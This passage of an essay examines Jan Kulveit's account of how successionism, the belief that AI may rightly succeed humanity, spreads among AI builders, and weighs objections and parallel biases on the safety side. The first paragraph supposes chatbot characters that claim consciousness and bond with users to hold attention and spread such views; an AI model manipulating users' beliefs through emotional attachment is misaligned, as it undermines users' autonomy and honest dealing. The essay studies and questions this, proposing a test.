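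AI systems could also spread these ideas. Kulveit points out that a chatbot character that claims to be conscious and bonds with its user is more likely to hold the user's attention, and so to spread. Companies counter this by training their assistants to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious. He isn't sure which pressure will be stronger. Researchers could test whether chatbots spread these ideas by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different characters and asking their views on succession before and after. An effect among people who have never worked in AI would show that successionism can spread without guilt about building AI.

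A more basic objection is that we can't tell whether a belief is true from its origin. The argument from experience might be a good one even if an engineer accepts it because it is comforting. Kulveit agrees and says he is setting the truth of these ideas aside, but he also calls them "false and dangerous". Readers who already share that opinion will find his explanation more convincing than the evidence so far justifies. He adds that philosophy can produce a plausible argument for nearly any conclusion, and that most people can't tell the good ones from the bad. That is as much a reason to be suspicious of the arguments against successionism as of the arguments for it.

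Similar explanations fit Kulveit's own side. Believing that the world is in danger and that few people understand why can make someone feel important. A very high estimate of the danger can even be a relief, because if disaster is nearly certain, failing to prevent it is nobody's fault. Safety researchers' careers also depend on the danger being real, as Andreessen often points out. And some AI builders may never feel the tension, because they have seen technology improve people's lives and assume it will go on doing so.

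Kulveit hopes that knowing about the process will protect people from it. He advises people to stop and think before accepting a surprisingly neat answer to their worries about AI, especially one that makes them the hero. This advice could help both engineers who believe they are creating the next stage of the universe and campaigners who believe they are saving the world from those engineers.
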